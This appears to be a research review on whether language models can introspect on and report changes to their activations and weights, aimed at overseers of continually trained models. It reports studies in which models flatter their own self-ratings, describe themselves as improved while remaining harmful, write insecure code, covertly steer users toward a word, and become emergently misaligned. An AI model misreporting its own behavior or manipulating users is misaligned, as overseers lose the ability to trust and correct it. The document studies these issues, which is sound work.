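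Naming the kind of disturbance was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B improved steadily as both kinds grew stronger. Qwen3-32B, given the labels "masking" and "jitter", correctly chose "jitter" for 86.7 percent of the noisy sentences when the noise was at full strength. Fornasiere and colleagues tried 50 unrelated pairs of labels on these two models, and none produced the same pattern. Lederman and Mahowald's explanation does not fit this result well, since random noise should not steer a model toward the word "jitter". Developers sometimes use dropout in training, so a model that recognized it might be able to tell that it was being trained, but not what the training was changing.

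### Information present and information reported

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked how much a correct report requires of a model. They used OLMo 3 32B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training. At each checkpoint they altered one of nine sentences, asked the model which one they had altered, and trained a probe to identify it from the model's activations.

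After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right 98.3 percent of the time and the model 11.1 percent, the rate for guessing. In the released base model, which has had no assistant training, the probe scored 99.1 percent and the model 89.6 percent. Even with random weights, before any training, the probe scored 37.2 percent. The location of a strong disturbance is thus easy to find in the activations, and the model mainly has to learn to turn it into an answer. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can succeed at this task without broad access to its own computation.

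Fornasiere and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They expect that a simple probe could distinguish dropout from noise, and think the real puzzle is how a model connects the difference to the right words. This answers the objection for the naming results, but the location results remain open to Rubin and colleagues' criticism. However, their comparison does not show that the model uses the same signal as the probe. The gap between the model's accuracy and the probe's also depends on the settings. With the injection at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy was only 37.7 percent, while the probe still reached 83.1 percent.

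### The same test before and after training

Several of these experiments tested one model's ability to detect injections at different stages of training, which is the closest they come to studying continual learning. Macar and colleagues compared published checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B. The base model and the version trained to imitate example replies gave many false alarms and could not tell runs with an injection from runs without one. The ability appeared with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favor the better one. Fornasiere and colleagues found that the base version of the same model could already locate a disturbance, but answered at chance when asked whether there had been one. Pretraining seems to make the model sensitive to disturbances, and preference training seems to teach it to answer "no" reliably when there was none.

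To find out which part of DPO mattered, Macar and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for the imitation-trained checkpoint on 5,000 preference pairs. Standard DPO raised the detection rate from 11.5 points below the false-alarm rate to 14.4 points above it. Imitating only the preferred replies did not help, and swapping the preferred and rejected replies made detection worse. The subject of the data made little difference. A system that keeps learning could therefore gain or lose the ability to report disturbances as a side effect of training for another purpose.

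Training can also keep a model from reporting changes to its activations that it is able to detect. When Macar and colleagues disabled the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, the detection rate for changes of moderate strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while the false alarm rate rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse requests.

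Training models directly on the task can greatly improve their performance. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained LoRA adapters for seven models to report injections and tested them on unfamiliar concepts. The best model named the right concept 71.2 percent of the time, and no model gave a false alarm in the main test. Hahami, Sinha and Jain trained small Llama models to identify the altered sentence.

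| Training | Ability measured | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, OLMo-3.1-32B | detection rate minus false-alarm rate | −11.5 points | +9.8 points | Macar and colleagues |
| DPO with preferences reversed, same model | the same | −11.5 points | −21.8 points | Macar and colleagues |
| from 8.4 billion tokens to release, OLMo 3 32B | finding the altered sentence among nine | 11.1% | 89.6% | Rubin and colleagues |
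| reporting injections, Qwen 2.5 32B | detecting unfamiliar concepts | 7.9% | 95.5% | Rivera and Africa |
| reporting injections, Llama 3 8B | the same | 8.1% | 43.3% | Rivera and Africa |
| locating injections, Llama-1B | finding the altered sentence among ten | 9.6% | 60.6% | Hahami and colleagues |
| locating injections, Llama-8B | the same | 16.8% | 28.3% | Hahami and colleagues |

The figures for the small Llama models are averages over many layers and strengths. At its best settings, Llama-8B already scored 100 percent before training, so training widened the range of injections it could locate. Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill transferred to judging which of two injections was stronger. But Llama-1B's average on that task rose from 30.2 to 52.2 percent, only slightly above the 50 percent expected by chance.

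The trained models may have learned quite a narrow skill. Rivera and Africa's trained Gemma 2 9B detected 89 percent of injections built by the method used in training, but only 1 percent of those built by a method that gives vectors in a different direction. It had learned to recognize a family of directions, and the next update to a model that keeps learning may not resemble them. A model may also learn to report something that merely accompanies the state in question. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that ordinary fine-tuning has this effect when models report internal signals such as the activation of a single neuron. Training on values the researchers had deliberately altered made the reports more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data.

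Detection training also made the models worse in other ways. Gemma 2 9B's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82.8 to 13.0 percent. Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1 to 23 percent, even without an injection. When Rivera and Africa applied Gemma's adapter at 70 percent of its strength, the mathematics score recovered to 66.5 percent, but detection fell from 95 to 77 percent. At half strength, detection was 43 percent. Partly reversing the weight change is therefore enough to remove much of the skill, without any training against it.

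### From an injection to a weight update

An injection can imitate a weight update exactly, but only for one input. The small network's old weights turn (1, 2) into (2, 3). Adding the vector (0, −1) to that output gives (2, 2), the same result as the updated weights W′. In general,

$$W'x = Wx + \Delta W\,x$$

so from the point of view of later layers, an update to one layer amounts to an injection of ΔW x. If the update is a rank-1 adapter BA, the injected vector is always a multiple of the column B, and the input sets its size. For the small network it is (0, −1) when the input is (1, 2), (0, −0.6) for (3, 0), and zero for (2, −1).

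Always adding the same vector to a model's activations is equivalent to changing a bias, a parameter that a layer adds to its output. Macar and colleagues trained such a vector into Gemma, and it raised the model's detection of other injected vectors by 74.7 percentage points without adding false alarms. They did not test whether the model could report the trained vector itself.

This equivalence makes injection experiments somewhat relevant to weight updates, but an update is probably much harder to notice. In Lindsey's main test, the injection starts partway through a conversation, so the model can compare the disturbed activations with undisturbed ones from earlier text. Location tests also leave most of the sentences unaltered. After an update, the new weights process the whole conversation from the first word, so the model has no undisturbed activations for comparison.

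The injections are also large. Rubin and colleagues' main results come from vectors four times as long as a typical activation. The Gemma model that Rivera and Africa trained detected almost no injections below a strength of 1 and more than 90 percent of them at a strength of 2. If a model's ability to report updates to its parameters had a similar threshold, many small updates could change the model substantially without any one of them crossing it.

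An injection also leaves the weights that would detect it unchanged, whereas training can alter them, including the gates and evidence carriers. If a retrained model answers "no", the update may have been too small to detect, or it may have strengthened the gates. An overseer could inject known vectors into every new checkpoint and measure the detection and false-alarm rates again. Composer would need this calibration every five hours, and the results still wouldn't show whether the model can detect its latest update.

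Weights are easier to ask about than activations in one respect, because a question does not change them unless the system later trains on the conversation. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, showed how much a question can change activations by using probes to track states such as interest and wellbeing in eight models. A request for a rating moved the probed state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. The ratings mostly followed the state after the question, not the earlier state the researchers wanted to measure.

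Pearson-Vogel and colleagues came closest to asking about weights directly. In some trials they falsely told Qwen that someone had fine-tuned its weights toward a concept, when they had only injected a vector. With the explanatory document in the prompt, the model distinguished injected from clean runs with 84 percent accuracy under the false description and 70 percent under the true one. Under the false description, the model was confirming a change to its weights that had never happened, so a "yes" to that question does not show whether the cause was a lasting update or a temporary disturbance.

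## Experiments that change a model's behavior by training and ask it to describe the change

Training changes a model's weights, so its effects persist after a conversation ends, unlike those of an injected vector. To test whether a model can report such a change, researchers train it on examples that show a new behavior without describing it, then ask the model about that behavior. They grade the answer against what the model does.

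### Predicting its own answers

To test for privileged access, Binder and colleagues ask a model what the second character of its reply to a given prompt would be. The prompt might ask for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji". In a separate conversation, they give the model the prompt itself. If it replies "Togo", the correct prediction was "o". The model has to predict without writing out any reasoning, so it can't draft the reply first and copy the character from it.

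Models predicted their own behavior poorly before they were trained to do it. Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior from six sets of tasks and tested it on six other sets. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent, Llama 3.1 70B's from 26.4 to 48.5 percent, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3 to 37.3 percent.

GPT-4o, trained on the same kind and number of examples of Llama's behavior, predicted Llama with 31.8 percent accuracy, compared with Llama's 48.5 percent for itself. Llama, trained on GPT-4o's behavior, reached 36.6 percent, compared with GPT-4o's 49.4 percent for itself. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, the gap can't be due to one of them being more capable. More data did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting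 itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

The models also learned to estimate the probabilities of their answers, although their training examples recorded only the most likely answer. For example, if a model continuing a list of animals writes "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, it should predict a 70 percent chance that the second character is "a". On a task like this, training Llama on its own behavior reduced the average gap between its predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points. Training on another model's behavior reduced the gap only to 21.3.

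The method failed on tasks that required looking further ahead. GPT-4o predicted the third word of its reply no better than if it had always guessed the most common answer. Models struggled to name the main character of a story they would write, and could not tell whether their answers would be biased toward an opinion. Training in self-prediction also brought no consistent gains on broader tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with copies of the same model. An overseer's questions, such as whether a model would cut corners during a long coding job, seem closer to these tasks than to predicting the second character of an answer like "Togo".

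### Changing the answers and asking again

In their second experiment, Binder and colleagues further trained the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behavior, using 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training included no questions about the model's own behavior, but it changed how the model answered other prompts. They then picked prompts outside the training set on which the model's answer had changed, and compared its predictions with both its old and its new behavior.

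| Property to predict | Matches old behavior | Matches new behavior |
|---|---|---|
| first word | 22.5% | 43.6% |
| second character | 23.7% | 33.8% |
| third character | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| whether the answer takes a given ethical stance | 24.0% | 76.0% |
| whether the answer is among certain options | 33.6% | 66.4% |
| average across properties | 21.7% | 35.4% |

The predictions had changed along with the behavior. Two of the rows are less impressive than they look. Questions about ethical stance and listed options have only two possible answers, and the correct answer had switched on these prompts, so each pair of figures adds up to 100 percent and random guessing would score 50 percent in both columns. GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 gave weaker ones.

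This experiment bears more directly on continual learning than the others on trained behavior, because the model learned to predict itself before an update and could still do so afterward. That skill may not survive larger updates. When Binder and colleagues changed the behavior with a larger set of examples, the models lost the ability to predict themselves. Composer's updates use far more data, so a similar model might need to practice self-prediction again with every release. The researchers also never asked GPT-4o whether it used to answer differently.

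### Tendencies that the training never names

Betley, Bao and colleagues asked for something more general than the next answer in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained models on examples of a tendency, then asked the models to describe it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reused three of their settings:

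- In economic decisions, the model learns to prefer, say, a 50 percent chance of a large reward to a smaller but certain one.
- In coding tasks, it learns to write programs with security flaws.
- In a game called Make Me Say, it learns to steer a person into saying a word such as "ring" without using the word itself or revealing that there is a game.

Betley and colleagues' models could describe tendencies they had learned in training, although no training example described those tendencies and nothing in the prompt revealed them. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure.

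Bozoukov and colleagues looked for the smallest weight change that would give a model a new behavior it could also describe, and found that a rank-1 adapter on a single layer was enough. With it, Gemma 2 9B correctly described its taste for risk in all its answers, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model acknowledged its insecure code in 85 percent. In Make Me Say, Gemma 2 27B revealed the target word in 66 percent of answers for "ring" and 56 percent for "spring". A far larger adapter did only slightly better in Make Me Say and no better on the other tasks. When the researchers replaced the adapter with one fixed vector added to the activations, the scores were 100 percent for risk, 87 percent for insecure code, 66 percent for "ring" and 61 percent for "spring".

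One direction in the activations can produce both the behavior and the description of it. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, had already argued that LoRA training often amounts to adding a constant vector, although the vectors they extracted from adapters generalized less well than the adapters did. This suggests that a model may be able to describe its new behavior without examining itself. One test question asked for a one-word answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A vector that makes the model more likely to choose a risky lottery may also make it more likely to answer "risk". Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions. When they used either one in the other's setting, only 10 to 22 percent of answers described the tendency in question.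 If the model were using a general faculty for self-description, the two vectors would probably have had more in common.

If a constant push produces the reports, they should get worse when a behavior appears only under special conditions. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) proposes training a separate adapter to elicit such reports, and finds that the effect does weaken when the behavior is hidden behind a trigger. Such an update resembles the one to the small network, which had no effect on the input (2, −1). Unless the question itself sets off the trigger, the activations may contain little for the model to report. An overseer's own tests are also most likely to miss changes that show up only on rare inputs.

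### Preferences with numbers attached

A one-word answer about risk is easy to get right by luck or association. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made the task harder by asking for quantities. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth shopping for condos. For each of them they drew five random numbers between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options (ceiling height, natural light and so on). The decision-maker picks whichever option o has the higher score

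$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute i, rescaled so that attributes are comparable, and $\omega_i$ is the random number for that attribute. Plunkett and colleagues call these numbers attribute weights. They are preferences, and have nothing to do with the billions of weights in the network.

As a made-up example with two attributes, suppose Macbeth's numbers are 80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height. A condo with values 0.5 and 0.9 scores 40 − 36 = 4, and one with values 0.3 and 0.1 scores 24 − 4 = 20. Macbeth chooses the second, which is darker and has a lower ceiling. Common sense would not predict this choice, which is why the numbers are drawn at random.

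Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 such choices each, 50 per decision-maker, without showing them the numerical weights behind the choices. They then used another 50 choices per decision-maker to infer the preferences each model had actually learned. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
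|---|---|---|
| intended preferences and acquired preferences | .84 | .87 |
| the trained model's reports and its acquired preferences | .54 | .50 |
| the untrained model's reports and the trained model's preferences | .10 | −.01 |
| reports after practice at reporting and acquired preferences | .74 | .75 |

The correlations for the untrained models were near zero, so the trained models' reports were not just guesses based on what most people like in a condo. The trained models' reports were informative but rough. With a correlation of .54, they account for about 29 percent of the variation in the preferences. If the values followed a bell curve, such reports would get the direction of a preference right about 68 percent of the time.

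For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to state the correct numbers for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. This training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the experiment had not instilled. For 100 new characters, whose tastes the models had to make up, the correlation rose from .46 to .71 in GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 in GPT-4o-mini. The best reported result for people describing their own choices is about .80.

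### A fact stored beside the behavior

None of this establishes that the models looked inward. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to choose in a certain way may also have trained it, as a side effect, to describe itself that way. Training on fifty of Macbeth's choices could separately encode in the weights a disposition to choose condos with low ceilings and a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings". The model could then recall the fact as it would recall that Macbeth is a Scottish nobleman. The report would match the behavior because both came from the same data. This reading is quite natural here because the questions are about a character the model is playing.

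A model's report of such a change wouldn't count as introspection under Binder and colleagues' definition, because a strong model with the same training data could match it. Plunkett and colleagues needed only 50 choices and a standard statistical method to estimate each set of preferences, and an outsider could do the same with the training examples. An outsider could also infer the trained behavior of a model from the thousands of insecure programs it was trained on. An overseer who has the data could therefore learn as much by analyzing it as by asking the model. The model's answer is most useful when the data is missing or too large to examine.

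Whether a model's report draws on a stored fact about its disposition or on the disposition itself matters more when learning continues. If a later update changes the model's choices but not the stored fact, a report based on that fact will be out of date, even if it was accurate when tested. A report that depends on the disposition itself would change with it. One test after one round of training cannot distinguish these cases.

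Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different objection. A model might predict itself better than another model can only because it resembles itself more. They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences that differ in grammar. For each pair they computed how strongly a model favors one sentence,

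$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

and compared this with its answer to a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" A model with privileged access should give answers that follow its own probabilities more closely than those of a near-twin, such as a copy trained from a different random start.

Song and colleagues found no such advantage. Similar models matched each other's answers better than dissimilar ones, but a model had no further advantage in matching its own. The match was weak throughout, with correlations of no more than .25 on grammar. A second experiment, in which the models chose the next word of a text, gave the same result, even for nonsense text, which has no right answer that could make the models agree. Song and colleagues suspect that Binder and colleagues' result partly reflects uncontrolled differences between the models. The original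 training text of Betley and colleagues' models might already have linked unsafe code with descriptions of it as unsafe.

The findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Song and colleagues did not train their models to self-report, and Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly before such training. A newly updated model can also be compared with its previous checkpoint, which is nearly identical. Binder and colleagues made roughly that comparison in their second experiment, where they scored the changed GPT-4o's predictions against both its old and new behavior. The predictions fit the new behavior better, and differences between model families can't explain this because both versions came from the same model. The experiment did not test how well the old version would have predicted the new version's behavior if it had been trained on the new version's answers.

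In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh and colleagues tested whether a model needs to use its internal states to pass some of these tests. Two other groups had labeled texts according to a model's activations, shown the model some of the labeled examples, and asked it to label more. Singh and colleagues trained a probe to predict the same labels from the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before the first layer processes them. The probe matched or beat the models. For example, on labels for how strongly Gemma 3 27B held to a fact when the prompt contradicted it, the probe scored 57 percent and the model 48. When Singh and colleagues scrambled the labels in another of these tasks so that the meaning of the text no longer helped predict them, Llama 3.1 8B did little better than always guessing the most common label.

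This doesn't refute Binder or Plunkett, whose experiments work differently. Singh and colleagues accept that a model that simulates its own answer has privileged access, but they hold introspection to a stricter standard, which this doesn't meet. They say Plunkett and colleagues used strong controls, but that the reports might come from stored self-knowledge. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen3-32B in a prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, and the model often reported that someone had tampered with its activations. A model that notices it is behaving oddly may be just as unreliable about whether an update or an instruction caused it.

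### Checking whether deciding and reporting share a cause

A disposition and a separately stored fact should occupy different parts of the weights. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) turns this into a test that does not require reading the model's report. The paper counts a report as introspection only if it is both faithful, meaning it matches the model's choices, and grounded, meaning it comes from the process that produces those choices.

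They trained adapters for the Qwen3 models on 100 characters with random preferences, as in the earlier study. In the 32-billion-parameter model, choices developed much faster than reports. At checkpoint 1000, the model's choices correlated at .82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only .25 with its choices. By checkpoint 3000, these correlations had risen to .92 and .83, although nobody had trained the model to report.

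Removing the adapter layer by layer suggested that the later checkpoint depended on layers five or six places earlier in the network than the first one did. Atkinson and colleagues think the model can put a preference into words only if the preference is available before the layers that produce the words. A test on a 14-billion-parameter model supports this. The model could not report its preferences when training altered all 40 layers, but did markedly better when training was confined to the first 10, 15 or 20.

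For the main test they used the two checkpoints as fixed bases. On top of each they trained small adapters for a single new character, and kept 32 matched pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the one on the later base reported well. The test then has three steps:

1. Turn the small adapter up gradually from zero while the model makes choices, and score how much each of its components contributes to the change in the output. The scores form a vector $a_{\text{decide}}$.
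2. Do the same while the model reports its preferences, which gives $a_{\text{report}}$.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

$$\frac{a_{\text{decide}} \cdot a_{\text{report}}}{\lVert a_{\text{decide}} \rVert\, \lVert a_{\text{report}} \rVert}$$

A value of 1 would mean that the same components matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and a value of 0 would mean that the patterns are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In faithful models, the contributions to both tasks were largest at layer 38. In unfaithful models, the contributions to reporting also peaked at layer 38, but those to deciding peaked at layer 49, which would be too late to inform the report if Atkinson and colleagues are right about the wording.

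They confirmed the overlap by intervention. They ranked the small adapter's matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task came back. Unfaithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as faithful ones to recover the same share of the effect.

This is better evidence for a link between behavior and report than any accuracy score, but it can't yet be used to reliably detect unfaithful reports. The similarity scores of the two groups overlap, so a low score is weak evidence about an individual model, and a faithful model with a low score may be what Atkinson and colleagues call a correct confabulator. All the faithful models were also trained from the later checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones from the earlier checkpoint, so comparing the groups can't fully separate faithfulness from the amount of prior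 training. And a shared component could still be a stored fact, if the model uses "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" both to choose and to report. Singh and colleagues would not call that introspection. It would still be useful in a model that keeps learning, because an update to the shared component should change the choice and the report together. Nobody has tested whether reports with high similarity scores stay accurate for longer.

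### When the training continues

Most of these experiments measure a model once, after one round of training, but Atkinson and colleagues' checkpoints show how much the timing can matter. Their 32-billion-parameter model learned to make good decisions first and needed about 64,000 more training choices to give good reports, if the checkpoint numbers count training steps of 32 choices each. A company that released a new version every few hours could easily release one from that interval, which would act on its new preferences while describing them badly. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models never learned to report well, and their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which is worse than guessing. However, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model learned to report without the delay, and the Qwen model's drop in accuracy early in training largely disappeared when it could reason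 in writing before it answered.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) followed models through a change and back again in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. Training on narrowly flawed data can make a model harmful in general, so they trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they had the models rate themselves and scored the models' behavior from 0 (harmless) to 1, using the worst of ten replies to each provocative prompt.

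Self-ratings rose and fell with behavior, with a rank correlation of .79 across 15 models. But after the corrective training, the trivia models' self-ratings fell further than their harmful behavior did. Their average score for harmful behavior dropped from 0.71 to 0.43, while their self-rating dropped from 0.62 to 0.14. The largest model's behavior did recover, from 0.80 to 0.18, but the two smaller models remained clearly harmful while describing themselves as much improved. An overseer who relied on these self-ratings to decide when to end the corrective training would have stopped too early.

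The wrong answers may explain part of this pattern. A model that has simply learned to answer questions incorrectly will call itself harmful when asked, and will call itself harmless once it has relearned to answer correctly, regardless of how it behaves when provoked. But wrong answers can't explain all of it, because the models trained on insecure code also rated themselves as more harmful. Their self-ratings averaged 0.36, their behavior scored 0.39, and both figures fell after the corrective training.

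Training a system on its self-reports can also change its behavior. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 became misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and its statements about itself changed and became generally inconsistent. Researchers then trained the original GPT-4.1 on those statements, and it became misaligned too, at a slightly higher rate than the model that had made them. Training on self-reports from the unaltered model had no similar effect. A system that retrains on its own conversations would need to filter out such statements, or its answers to questions about one update could affect the next.

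Even Vaugrante and colleagues asked the model the same questions at each stage and compared the answers themselves. Bozoukov and colleagues come closer to asking the model to describe a change. In one question, they tell it that fine-tuning has altered how it chooses between lotteries and ask in which direction. But a model that had always favored risk could also answer "risk".

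## Training a model on records of its own behavior

A direct way to teach a model about itself is to measure what it does and train it on the results. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried this on four models in *Strangers to Themselves*. They also tested a larger group of models without this training, to see how much a model's account of its behavior is specific to that model.

### Self-descriptions without the training

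The larger group had twelve entries. Six were small and mid-sized models, and the other six were three bigger models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each entered once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations, covering behavior such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking an airline's rules while serving its customers.

In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. After each correct answer, the user insists that a different option is right, and the researchers record how often the model gives in. The model also predicts this rate for each subject. Its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, so a model scores high if it predicts higher rates for the subjects in which it gives in more often. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0 percent for every subject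 and therefore scored zero.

| Who answers, and about whom | Information given | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| the model, about itself | description of the situation | +0.04 |
| the model, about AI agents in general | description of the situation | +0.16 |
| the model, about itself | its own record in other situations | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | the same record | +0.28 |
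| the model, about itself | the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| the model, about AI agents in general | the exact test questions | +0.28 |
| other models, about themselves | the exact test questions | +0.35 |
| nobody (average measured behavior of other models) | none | +0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. When the model could see the exact questions, asking about its own behavior scored +0.24 and asking the general question scored +0.28. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to +0.03, so the personal question may be no worse than the general one, but it is at most slightly better. Each model's answers also fit other models' behavior (+0.25) almost as well as its own (+0.27). On two of the evaluations, models seemed to have an advantage in predicting themselves on the data that Blandfort and Pawar used to choose their prompts,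 but it disappeared on the test data.

Where all models behave alike, there is little for any of them to know about itself. This is nearly the case in the knowledge evaluation, where only about 4 percent of the reliable variation is specific to one model. The share is about 97 percent for breaking the airline's rules, but models predicted their own behavior there at only +0.11, even with the test material. That behavior was hard to predict because the models saw only the start of a long interaction. The bigger models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate, though the interval, from −0.12 to +0.17, does not rule out a real improvement.

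Asking about "you" did make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general. With the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On the knowledge evaluation, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher. The more flattering answer was sometimes more accurate. When models had only a description of reward hacking (here, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points), their estimates averaged 2 points too low for themselves and 31 points too high for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

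A self-report that describes AI assistants in general is a poor way to track a model that keeps learning, because updating one assistant barely changes what is true of assistants in general. Training shifted models' self-descriptions in the experiments with insecure code and wrong trivia answers, but those updates were designed to produce one strong and unusual tendency.

### One round of training

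For the training study, Blandfort and Pawar wanted a behavior that a model could not predict from general knowledge of AI. They took yes-or-no questions in 151 categories from a set published by Anthropic. In each category, "yes" affirms the behavior being asked about in some questions, and "no" affirms it in others. If a model affirms a behavior 70 percent of the time when the affirming answer is "yes", but 50 percent of the time when it is "no", the model has what they call an acquiescence gap of 20 points. These gaps differ across models, even though the models say yes at similar rates.

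The training examples showed a model several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the model's own measured rate, such as 83. Blandfort and Pawar write the procedure as

$$G(M) = \text{finetune}(M_0,\ \text{behavior}(M))$$

Here $M_0$ is the original model, and behavior(M) is the measured record of some version M. Training $M_0$ on that record produces a new version. In the experiment, M was $M_0$ itself, so each model learned from a record of its own behavior before the training. The researchers then measured each trained model again and compared its predictions with both its new behavior and the old record, on 40 categories left out of the training.

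| Model | Before training: fit to own behavior | After: fit to new behavior | After: fit to old record | Movement in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | .463 | .934 | .736 | .269 |
| Gemma-4-31B | .761 | .949 | .942 | .051 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | .762 | .851 | .949 | .117 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −.173 | .719 | .713 | .042 |

Training improved all four models' predictions of their own behavior, but it also changed that behavior. The same weights produce a model's answers and its statements about those answers, so adjusting the weights to improve the statements can also alter the answers. In the small network, training on one input likewise changed the output for another.

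Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a trained model partly describes the model it was before training, and they give Llama as the main example. Their figures suggest the opposite for Llama. Its predictions fit its new behavior (.934) much better than the old record (.736), and the true fit to its new behavior is probably higher still, because they measured that behavior on a smaller sample than they used for the other models. Qwen's predictions do fit the old record better, and for Gemma and DeepSeek the two figures are almost equal.

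Their claim that the two figures agree more closely when behavior moves less is better supported. The figures differ by .006 for DeepSeek, .007 for Gemma, .098 for Qwen and .198 for Llama, and the models rank in the same order by movement, shown in the last column. Part of this pattern is automatic, because a model that hasn't changed must fit its old and new behavior equally well. Small movement also did not make predictions accurate, since DeepSeek moved least and had the lowest fit to its new behavior.

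### The fixed-point problem

Training a model on a record of its behavior changes that behavior, and measuring the model again and training it on the new record changes it again. The model's report becomes accurate only at a fixed point, where training on a record produces a model that behaves as the record describes.

For example, suppose a model says yes to 60 percent of some kind of question. Suppose also that training the original model on a record with a yes rate of b percent produces a model that reports a rate of b percent but says yes 30 + 0.4b percent of the time.

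| Round | Trained on, and reports | Actually does | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| 2 | 54 | 51.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 51.6 | 50.64 | 0.96 |

The process settles at 50, because 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 50. In general, if $b_t$ is the behavior after round t, s the part of behavior that does not depend on the record, and k the strength of the feedback, then

$$b_{t+1} = s + k\,b_t, \qquad b^* = \frac{s}{1-k}, \qquad b_t - b^* = k^t\,(b_0 - b^*)$$

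Subtracting $b^* = s + k\,b^*$ from the first equation gives the last one, so each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by $k$. By the end, the model's report is accurate, but the model says yes less often than it did before this training. Chang and Lipson's regenerated network came to describe itself accurately in a similar way.

The process converges from any starting point only if k lies strictly between −1 and 1. If k is 1, behavior moves by s every round, so there is no fixed point unless s is zero. If k is −1, behavior can alternate forever. With the rule 100 − b, a model that starts at 60 reports 60 and does 40, then reports 40 and does 60. If k is below −1, the swings grow.

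A k above 1 pushes behavior away from the fixed point. The rule −20 + 1.4b also has a fixed point at 50, but a model that starts at 60 goes to 64, then 69.6, and so on up to the limit of 100 percent. Its self-report of 100 then matches its behavior exactly, so an overseer who checked only the accuracy of the reports would not notice that the behavior had changed in a way nobody wanted.

A real model has many rates, and training on one can change the others. The number k then becomes a matrix, and the rates converge from every starting point only if all its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1. Blandfort and Pawar's table covers only one round, which is not enough to calculate the eigenvalues, so we don't know whether their models would have converged.

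*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies a closely related problem in statistics, in which predictions change what they predict. For example, if a bank judges a borrower to be risky and charges a high interest rate, default becomes more likely. The paper proves that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and the data change little enough in response to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the limit on the response as ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, γ is the minimum curvature and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. A large language model's loss is not strongly convex in its weights, so the theorem does not guarantee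 convergence here.

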